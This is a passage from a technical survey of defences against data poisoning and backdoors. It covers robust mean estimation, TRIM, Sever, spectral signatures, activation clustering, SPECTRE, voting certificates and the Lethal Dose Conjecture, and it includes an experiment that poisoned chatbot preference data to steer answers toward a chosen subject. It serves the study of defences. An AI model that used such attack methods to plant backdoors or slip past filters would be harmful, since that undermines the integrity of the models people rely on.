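The minority assumption guarantees that the points a filter keeps overlap with the clean points. Suppose the filter keeps at least a share 1 − b of the data, and the clean points also make up at least 1 − b. The two sets then have at least 1 − 2b of the data in common. If neither set varies much in any direction, the mean of each must be close to the mean of the common part, so the two means must be close to each other. Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020) give a short proof of this kind in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*.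 At b = 1/2 the overlap can be empty, and the argument fails. The smallest possible error for data with bounded variance also grows without limit as contamination approaches one half. Deshmukh and colleagues give it as order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), where ε is the contaminated share. Leaving out the constant, this is 0.35σ at 10% contamination, 1.4σ at 40% and 4.9σ at 49%.

The proven constants are too weak to use directly. Liu and colleagues' error bound is about 7.7σ√a, where a is the contamination plus a small tolerance. At a = 10%, the estimate could be off by up to 2.4σ. Their theorem also requires a to be below one third and, for 100 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, about 2.6 billion samples.

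Fast, accurate methods tend to become unreliable when contamination is still well below one half. Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator has a near-optimal error up to about 28% contamination, and Deshmukh and colleagues' method has a breakdown point of about 29%. Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator also has a breakdown point of one half, but they warn that this means little for a method that is given ε. Any such method could avoid breaking down below one half by switching to the geometric median above a certain ε, even if its estimates became very inaccurate.

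Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter in 2017. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers at all because its tests were so conservative. So they adjusted the test until the filter discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points, which made the practical version depend on ε more directly than the theoretical one. With 10% contamination and 100 to 400 dimensions, the filter's error nearly matched that of averaging only the clean points, while the errors of the plain mean and the geometric median grew with the dimension. When estimating a covariance matrix with 5% contamination, the filter had an excess error of around 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the next best method. The researchers had generated the poison themselves and knew its share.

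They also added false points to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. A two-dimensional summary of the original data resembles a map of Europe. The false points destroyed this resemblance, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine points, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four data points, and a filter that relies on the majority cannot distinguish a small genuine group from a small false one.

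### Trimmed regression

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018) adapts trimming from estimating a mean to linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Its defence, TRIM, assumes that an attacker has added αn poisoned samples to n clean ones. TRIM fits a model to n randomly chosen samples, calculates the prediction error on every sample, and keeps the n samples with the smallest errors. It then fits a new model to these and repeats the process until the total error stops falling.

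The method requires α to be below 1, which is equivalent to ε being below one half. An α of 20% corresponds to an ε of 16.7%.

The accuracy guarantee again relies on overlap. Of the n samples that TRIM keeps, at most αn are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. TRIM could have chosen the n clean samples and the model trained on them. If it finds the best possible choice of samples and model, its total squared error on the n samples it keeps therefore cannot exceed that clean model's total on the n clean samples. Even if all of TRIM's error falls on the (1 − α)n clean samples it kept, their average error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's average. This factor is 1.25 at α = 20% and 2 at 50%, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1. However, TRIM may find only a locally best choice, which the guarantee does not cover.

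Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three datasets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each and poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. On the house prices, their strongest attack multiplied the squared error of one undefended model by 60. With TRIM, the error was never more than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data.

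However, they gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned samples. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, object that no defender has this number. They poisoned the same kinds of data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed shares from 0% to 10%. The error rose when the assumed share was too low, because poison stayed in, and when it was too high, because TRIM threw away clean data that the model needed. They conclude that a defender cannot simply choose a high figure to be safe.

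A defender may need b against some attacks but not others. Huber regression limits the influence of samples with large errors and does not use b. When Müller and colleagues poisoned the warfarin data at 2%, roughly the share supplied by an average contributor to the dataset, the median error across seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, while Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. But in Jagielski and colleagues' tests on house prices, Huber regression's error was three times that of the undefended model. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues' attack changed only the doses, which gives the poisoned samples large errors. Jagielski and colleagues' attack could also choose the features, and extreme features can pull the fitted model towards the poisoned samples until their errors look small.

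### Filtering gradients

Poison that the model fits well is a problem for any defence that ranks samples by their errors, including TRIM. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead applies the spectral filter to gradients. A sample's gradient shows how a small change in each model parameter would affect the error on that sample. When training ends, the gradients average to about zero. For poison to have shifted the model much, its gradients must be large and point in a similar direction, so they inflate the variance just as outliers do around a shifted mean.

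Sever trains a model in the usual way, computes every sample's gradient, and subtracts the average. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and scores each sample by the square of its gradient's length along that direction. It removes some of the highest-scoring samples, retrains, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. (Filters for backdoors, which the next section describes, run a similar computation on a neural network's internal representations.)

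The guarantee is that the average gradient on clean data ends up within order σ√ε of zero, where σ now bounds the spread of the clean gradients. The σ√ε limit does not depend on the number of parameters. For models with a convex loss, such as linear regression, a small gradient means the model is close to the best one, but a neural network can have a small gradient and still be a poor model.

Sever's stopping rule uses σ in theory, but in the experiments Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed share of samples computed from the true ε. For regression they removed ε/2 in each of four rounds, for a total of about twice the amount of poison. For classification they increased the share in case an attacker put all the poison in the smaller class. If that class is a quarter of the data and ε is 3%, the filter removes 6% of each class in each of two rounds.

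In one test, models predicted the activity of drug molecules, using 3,084 training samples with 410 features. With poison equal to 10% of the clean data, Sever had a squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 for a model trained without poison. Once the poison passed about 5.5%, most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they removed mainly clean samples, which increased the poison's influence.

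The other real dataset was 4,137 emails from the company Enron, which a classifier had to sort into spam and legitimate mail. Its error rate was 3% without poison. At 1% poison, the worst attack raised it to 7.3% with Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences. At 3% poison, Sever kept the error to 7% or less against 42 of 48 attacks, but the worst of the other six raised it to 13.5%. In those six attacks, the model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly at first, so they had a gradient of zero and a correspondingly low score. The filter could detect them only after it had removed the rest of the poison. A third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less in all six.

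These tests favoured the defence in the same way as those of TRIM, since Sever was given the amount of poison. They also involved only linear models, although Sever can in principle work with neural networks. Diakonikolas and colleagues also note that real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest. A single σ has to cover the widest direction, so the filter lets through more poison than necessary in all the others.

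## How do filters for backdoored data use it?

A backdoored network fits its poisoned samples well, so filters that look for large errors miss them. From 2018, researchers therefore built filters that examine the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers a later layer computes for each input.

A backdoored classifier assigns the attacker's chosen class both to genuine members of that class and to images containing the trigger. If the class is "bird", it classifies a real bird by its wings and beak, but a plane with the trigger by the trigger. The two kinds of image therefore often have different representations and form separate groups within the class. A filter has to find these groups and decide which one to remove. Most filters remove the smaller group because they assume that poisoned images are the minority.

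### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the idea behind the spectral filter to representations. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take one class at a time, compute the representation of every sample with that label, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, which is their top singular vector.
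4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned samples.
6. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The minority assumption enters at steps 4 and 5. Step 5 needs an assumed bound, given as a number of samples. Step 4 gives the poison high scores only if it is the smaller group. Suppose the averages of the two groups are a distance Δ apart and poison makes up a share ε of the class. The overall average lies between them, εΔ from the clean group and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. At ε = 10%, the poisoned group is nine times as far away, so its squared distance is 81 times as large. At 40% the ratio is only 2.25, and at one half the two groups score the same. (Above one half the ranking reverses, which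 a later section takes up.)

Because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the filter removes samples from all of them. With ten classes and an assumed maximum of 500 poisoned samples, it discards 7,500 samples to get rid of at most 500.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. They put a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on images from one class, labelled them as another class (the target), and added 250 or 500 of them to the training data. They report these amounts as 5% and 10% of the clean images in the target class, or about 0.5% and 1% of the whole dataset.

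Without the filter, the networks in the main results put between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images into the attacker's class. After filtering and retraining, that share fell to between 0% and 8.3%, always within one percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%. Even when the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, its worst case, the retrained network misclassified only 2% of triggered images. As with TRIM and Sever, the researchers knew how much poison they had added.

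The same computation did not work on raw pixels, because a one-pixel mark changes a photo far less than ordinary photos differ from each other. A network amplifies the mark because the mark predicts the label so well. Tran and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with cars, and the filter found every poisoned image.

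### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a lemma about when the filter can separate the two groups. Suppose that poison makes up a share ε < 1/2 of the class, and that the clean and poisoned representations each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. If the squared distance between the two means is at least

6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along the top direction separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean samples lie beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie within it.

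The guarantee requires more separation when the poison is rarer. The distance must be about 4.5σ at ε = 0.3, 11σ at ε = 0.05 and 24σ at ε = 0.01.

One reason is that the filter has to find the right direction. If the means of the clean and poisoned data are a distance Δ apart, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. At ε = 0.05 and a distance of 11σ, this is about 5.7σ², well above the σ² that clean data may have in some other direction. At ε = 0.01, the same distance adds only about 1.2σ², so the filter may pick a direction that has little to do with the poison.

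The poison also has to outrank unusual clean samples. If the defender knows only the variance of the clean data, as many as 1% of clean samples could lie 10σ from their mean. A small group of poisoned samples at that distance would be hard to distinguish from those clean samples.

So few samples would barely change an estimate of a mean, but a backdoor filter still has to remove them, since a few hundred may be enough to plant the backdoor.

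The lemma assumes unlimited data. A version for finite samples requires ε to be below 1/4, replaces the 6 with a 10, and needs on the order of (d log n)/ε samples, where d is the number of values in each representation and n is the number of samples. Ignoring constants, representations of 4,096 values with 5% poison would require more than a million samples in the class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, so the guarantee does not explain the good results there.

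### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for the two groups directly. They train a network on the untrusted data and record the outputs (activations) of its last hidden layer for every training sample. They sort the samples by label and compress each sample's activations to ten numbers. Then they split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every sample to the nearer one.

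This algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them consists of poisoned data. Chen and colleagues propose three such rules.

The first rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If the score is above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15, the defender treats the class as poisoned and removes the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that "the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data". Since the defender applies the method to one class at a time, the limit is half of each class, not half of the dataset.

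The second rule compares sizes. The defender decides that an attacker could have poisoned at most p% of a class, and removes any cluster smaller than that. Chen and colleagues do not fix a value for p, but their results show that it can't be close to 50. Most clean classes split fairly evenly, but two split 30/70. One poisoned class, with 30% poison, split 29/71. A defender can hardly tell these cases apart by size alone, so the rule becomes unreliable at around 30% poison.

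Under the third rule, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. The network mostly gives clean images the label they already have, but it mostly classifies poisoned images as what they really show, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Chen and colleagues found this rule the most reliable. The ratio of the first outcome to the second was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The rule doesn't compare cluster sizes, but it requires extra training and enough correctly labelled stop signs elsewhere in the data.

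On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison in the class, or on film reviews with 10%. These are large amounts of poison, though. In the traffic-sign data, Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less.

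### Filtering rarer poison

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested both filters on CIFAR-10 with smaller amounts of poison. The table gives the attack success rate (the share of triggered test images that the network put into the attacker's class) for a one-pixel trigger.

| Poisoned images (share of target class) | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
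|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (9.1%) | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 (4.8%) | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 (2.4%) | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, filtering by spectral signatures was worse than no filter, because it removed clean images and left the poison in. Tran and colleagues had removed backdoors planted with 250 images, so the result evidently also depends on the trigger, the class and the network. The version of activation clustering in this test was given the suspect cluster, but removed only a limited number of random samples from it. It therefore failed because the clusters didn't separate the poison from the clean data, not because it chose the wrong cluster.

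The spectral filter fails here because clean representations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 10 in their widest direction and 1 in another, and that poison making up 5% of the data lies 12 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 7.8. The filter misses it because it scores samples along the widest direction, where the variance is 100. If the defender first rescales the data so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, the poison's direction stands out. This matches the lemma, which requires the poison to be 110 units away before rescaling, when σ is 10, but only 11 units away afterwards.

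To rescale this way, the defender has to estimate the covariance of the clean data without knowing which samples are clean. SPECTRE does this with the robust methods of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It first reduces the 4,096 values in each representation to about a hundred or fewer, because the number of samples needed for a robust covariance estimate grows with the square of the dimension. After rescaling, it scores the samples and removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) introduced the scoring method, which raises a sample's score for adding to unusually large variance in any direction, not only the direction with the most variance.

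SPECTRE uses the contamination figure both to compute the robust estimate and to decide how many samples to remove. The robust estimate also depends on the minority assumption, because it treats the shape of the larger part of the data as the shape of clean data. Of the 125 poisoned images in the table, a version of SPECTRE without rescaling removed none. Rescaling with the ordinary covariance, which includes the poison, removed 51, and rescaling with the robust estimate removed 124. All these tests gave SPECTRE the true value of ε.

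### Filters without an upper bound

Some filters need no estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) assumes only that the attacker controls fewer than half of the samples. Training on poisoned samples usually doesn't help a network classify clean ones, or vice versa, so the method splits the data into subsets in which training on some samples helps the network classify the others. It then trains a network on each subset. Each network votes for every subset that it mostly classifies correctly, casting one vote for each sample it was trained on. The defender keeps the subsets whose vote totals exceed half the number of samples in the full dataset.

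Suppose 1,000 samples fall into two clean subsets, of 300 and 250 samples, and a poisoned subset of 450. Each clean subset receives 550 votes and the poisoned subset receives 450, so the defender keeps the clean data even though the poisoned subset is the largest. Against a standard backdoor attack, the method succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, while the best of three earlier defences succeeded in 5.

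*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses trusted data instead of a contamination figure. Its method, SCAn, treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all members of a class share, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, which follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn learns this distribution from a clean set 1% to 10% the size of the training data. It then tests whether one identity or two fit each class's representations better. If two fit much better, the class is probably poisoned.

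This test treats the two groups alike, so a class with 70% poison can look as mixed as one with 30%. To decide which group to remove, the defender still needs the minority assumption or information from the trusted data. SCAn also depends on variation being similar across classes. Tang and colleagues consider this reasonable for faces and traffic signs, but it is less obvious for classes as different as frogs and trucks.

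Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, look at how quickly a network learns each sample. They found that its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, because a trigger is easier to learn than the contents of a photo. Their method has two stages:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, train as usual, but whenever the loss on a sample falls below a set level, push it back up. Poisoned samples still tend to end up lowest. At the end of this stage, set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
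2. For the remaining passes, train the network to fit the other 99% and to unlearn the 1%.

The second stage works because all the poisoned samples connect the same trigger with the same class, so unlearning this connection on a few of them also weakens it for the rest. However, the 1% has to consist mostly of poisoned samples, so Li and colleagues assume that the true poisoned share is much larger than 1%. Most defences instead need the share to be below some limit.

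With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. On a clean dataset, it lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. The method does not need the poison to be a minority. With half of the dataset poisoned, it reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, one attack still succeeded only 5% of the time, but the other three succeeded 29%, 62% and 69% of the time. Li and colleagues say that the method breaks at this level, and that nobody should train on such a dataset anyway.

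A defender who removes samples instead of unlearning them may have to find nearly all the poison. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), which describes a successor to this method, reports that fewer than five poisoned samples in the supposedly clean data noticeably raised the attack success rate. But in Tran and colleagues' tests, missing 57 poisoned samples did little harm. The amount of poison a filter can safely miss therefore varies with the attack and the training method.

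### Later tests with weaker attacks

All these filters work best against strong attacks. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering and SCAn against two standard attacks, first with 5% poison and a strong trigger, then with 1% poison and a weaker trigger. It measured the chance that a filter ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average fell from 0.982 to 0.731 for activation clustering and from 0.985 to 0.685 for SCAn.

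Zhang and colleagues address this problem by training the defender's detection network with a procedure that strengthens its backdoor, so that it responds more strongly to the trigger. Across their tests, this raised the share of poisoned samples that the filters caught by about 34 percentage points on average. The defender would then discard this network and train another on the filtered data.

Attackers can also design poison to evade a particular filter, and some attacks avoid leaving a separable group. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 defences, including spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE, SCAn and Anti-Backdoor Learning, against 20 attacks. It describes an arms race in which new attacks quickly defeat each defence by violating the assumption behind it.

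### Backdoors and rare natural features

Even if a filter finds a small, separate group of examples, they may be genuine. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender cannot tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data without some further assumption.

Researchers pasted pictures of hats onto cat photos in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these photos tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. The hats worked as a backdoor, but a dataset could plausibly include some cats in hats without an attack. Similar effects occur even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label an image "deer".

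If 1% of the images show cats in hats, either an attacker has poisoned that 1% or all of the data are clean. The minority assumption can't rule out either explanation, unlike with the 1,000 weighings, because at most 1% of the data are poisoned either way. A filter that removes small groups will also remove rare genuine ones, as the spectral filter did with some of the Europeans in the genetic data.

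Activation clustering has trouble with such cases in practice. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tests it on backdoors that had arisen in networks without any attack. The silhouette scores for image sets containing these triggers overlapped with the scores for clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence relies on an assumption about something other than the amount of poison, even if its designers don't state it. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE require poisoned samples to have representations separate from those of clean samples. Jin and colleagues' method requires that poison not help the network with clean data. An attacker can violate this requirement by using poisoned images with correct labels.

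Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature improves the network's output on other examples that have it. For example, one more photo of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, but one more photo with grass in it hardly matters. Formally, if g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k of them, the strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). If p training examples contain the trigger, they assume it is stronger than any other feature that exactly p examples share.

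The filter relies on the trigger being the strongest feature in the data. The justification is that an attacker needs a strong trigger, because a backdoor works only if training on the poisoned examples greatly changes how the network responds to the trigger. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger's examples first. The filter therefore doesn't have to determine whether anyone planted the feature, but it may remove genuine data.

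To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other example, then searched for the group of p examples that support each other most. A defender doesn't know p, so the researchers tried several values, combined the results into a score for each example, and removed the 10% with the highest scores.

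In eight test settings, with 1.5% to 10% of the dataset poisoned, networks trained without a filter classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. With the new filter, they classified 83% to 85% correctly. Spectral signatures did about as well in two settings but reached only 13% in two others. SPECTRE made almost no difference in one setting with 1.5% of the data poisoned, although it had removed nearly every backdoor in its developers' tests. Jin and colleagues' filter beat the new one in six settings but did worse in the other two, where the poisoned images had correct labels and no changes besides the trigger. This fits the weakness that Khaddaj and colleagues had pointed out.

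The new filter lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, and few defenders could train 100,000 networks. Defenders would also still need to consider the amount of poison. In one setting with 5% poison, the assumption failed because there was too much of it. The networks had already learned the trigger so thoroughly that further examples made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on 30% of the data at a time instead of 50%, and removed 20% of the examples instead of 10%. They could see that these changes were necessary because they knew which examples they had poisoned.

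## How do defences based on voting and averaging use it?

A defender can also leave poisoned samples in the training data and limit the damage each one can do. One way is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote. A poisoned sample can then corrupt only one model's vote. The defender doesn't have to find the poisoned samples, but the corrupted votes have to be a minority.

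This is much stricter than requiring that only a minority of samples be poisoned. Suppose a defender splits 50,000 samples into 50 parts of 1,000 and trains a model on each. An attacker who gets one poisoned sample into each of 26 parts reaches a majority of the models with about 0.05% of the data. If 1% of the samples are poisoned and spread evenly, every part contains about ten of them, so every model is trained on some poisoned data.

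### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a defence with a guarantee for each answer. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Compute a whole number from each training sample, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Divide it by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the sample's part.
2. Train one model on each part.
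3. For a new input, count the models' votes and return the class with the most. In a tie, return the class that comes first in a fixed order.

The part a sample is assigned to depends only on the sample itself, so adding or deleting one sample cannot move any of the others. Levine and Feizi also sort the samples within each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so an unchanged part always produces the same model.

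The guarantee follows from counting votes. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by g votes. Adding or deleting one training sample changes one part, and so at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. After r changes the lead is still at least g − 2r, so the answer cannot change if r is less than g/2. (If g is even, exactly g/2 changes can produce a tie, which is broken by the fixed order.) An answer's certificate is the number of changes that are guaranteed not to alter it.

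For example, suppose 28 of 50 models classify a photo as a ship, 9 as a truck, and the other 13 as various other classes. The lead is 19, so the certificate is 9. If nine votes switch from ship to truck, the ship still leads by 19 to 18, but a tenth switch would put the truck ahead by 19 to 18. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine added samples but only four altered ones.

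The argument also works in reverse, so the defender can compute certificates from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker made at most nine changes, the models would have given the same answer without them. The defender can therefore run DPA without assuming a bound b, and needs one only afterwards, to judge whether the attacker could have made more than nine changes.

A certificate shows that the poison didn't determine the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The same applies to inputs with a backdoor trigger. The 2023 paper *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* treats Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) as a defence against backdoors provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

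Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes survived | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
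| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |

Even the best of these figures is below 1%. One reason is that k models can never survive more than k/2 changes. If each model has s training samples, the dataset contains ks samples, and the largest share that DPA can certify is

(k/2)/(ks) = 1/(2s).

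This is 2.5% for the MNIST models with 20 images each, and 0.05% for the CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 each. It would get close to one half only if each model learned from a single sample.

Using more models raises this ceiling but makes each model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a single model was right 56% of the time after training on 1,000 images, and 23% of the time after training on 50. With 1,000 models, the vote was right for only 45% of test images, so DPA could not certify half of the test images against even one change. Digits are easier to learn, and the MNIST models trained on 20 images each were right about half of the time, while their vote was right 93% of the time.

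An attacker who can change only labels is easier to resist, because every model can then learn from all the images, using labels only from its own part of the data. This version certified half of the test images against 645 changed labels on MNIST (1.1%) and 392 on CIFAR-10 (0.8%). In a test with only the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi certified every correctly classified image against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%). This is probably because images of 1s and 7s form two groups even without labels, so a model needs very few labels to learn which group is which.

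### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These results suggest that the tolerable share of poison depends on how much data a task needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N. The tolerable share would then be 1/n, up to a constant factor, or around 0.1% for a task that needs 1,000 samples.

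More precisely, n is the smallest number of clean samples from which some method gives the right answer for a particular input with at least a fixed probability. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and delete samples. The conjecture is that changing about N/n samples on average is enough to make any defence no more likely to be right than a random guess.

Intuitively, once the poisoned share reaches 1/n, a random batch of n samples will typically contain poison, so a learner that needs all n samples can no longer rely on getting a clean batch.

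Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two idealised tasks. In the first, the samples already fall into k clear groups, and the learner only has to match labels to groups, which takes on the order of k clean samples. If an attacker swaps the labels of half the samples in each of two groups, the learner can no longer tell from the data which of the two labels belongs to which group. Each group is 1/k of the data, so this alters 1/k of the dataset. That is 0.1% with 1,000 groups and 10% with ten. With two groups it is half, which fits the result for the digits 1 and 7.

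In the second task, there are m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each label and needs on the order of m samples. An attacker can make one input's labels useless by altering about half of its copies, or 1/(2m) of the data. In both tasks, as with the rare emails earlier, the limit is half of the relevant samples.

Wang and colleagues also consider k classes that each form a Gaussian cloud, where Δ measures how clearly the input is closer to its own class than to the next closest. They prove that the learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ samples and that an attacker needs to poison at most on the order of Δ/k of the data.

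This proof gives only a minimum for n, and the true n can be much larger when classes overlap or labels are unreliable. Suppose an input has two possible labels and is given the right one 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,100 clean labels to identify the right one with 90% confidence, so under the rule, the tolerable share of poisoned labels is around 0.02%. But an attacker has to alter 1% of the labels to make the two equally common, and until then a majority vote over enough labels still gives the right answer. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for very noisy tasks, at least if the constant factor is meant to be the same for every task.

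It also concerns only one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may therefore overestimate how much an attack can reduce a model's overall accuracy, because different inputs may require different poison and the same few samples may not work against all of them.

Where the rule holds, DPA is close to the best possible defence. If its models use the most efficient learning method and have about n samples each, it tolerates on the order of N/n changes. A defender can then improve it by finding a method that learns from less data. Wang and colleagues did this by also training the models on randomly altered copies of their images. Each model then needed about half as much data on CIFAR-10, and a third to a quarter as much on traffic signs. This let the researchers use more models without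 losing accuracy, which doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on traffic signs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also improves DPA, by using each sample in several models.

### Newer certificates

DPA assumes that a single bad sample can make a model vote for anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels it takes to switch each model's vote. Suppose eight of ten models vote for one class, one votes for another, and one for a third. An attacker has to switch four votes to change the result, so DPA would certify three changes. If switching each model's vote takes at least 50 changed labels, the true certificate is at least 199 changes.

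With this method, more models do not always help. For one kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 changed labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000. Both are lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, which used different models. But a single network trained on the whole dataset could certify some images against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data, while Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models could not certify any image against more than 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers only changes to labels.

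*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of correct software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid tool call. This is almost exactly the ceiling of 1/(2s), where s is the 100 examples given to each model. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. However, running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

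*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers networks that learn from linked items, such as papers that cite each other. If an attacker can change both labels and links, the data are too sparse to split into more than about ten parts, and voting certifies hardly any answers against even one change.

Voting can work much better in practice than its certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, to make models bring up a chosen subject such as Tesla. They split the data among 20 models, so probably every model had many poisoned samples and no certificate applied. Yet in all 24 comparisons, the attack succeeded less often against the vote than against a single model. Where the attack worked best against a single model, voting reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificate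 covers the most damaging changes possible, and this attack was far less damaging than those.

### Combining updates from clients

In federated learning the data are already divided among clients, and the server usually averages the updates they send each round. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious client can set a weighted average to any value, because it can send an update that cancels out all the others. The mean has a breakdown point near zero for the same reason.

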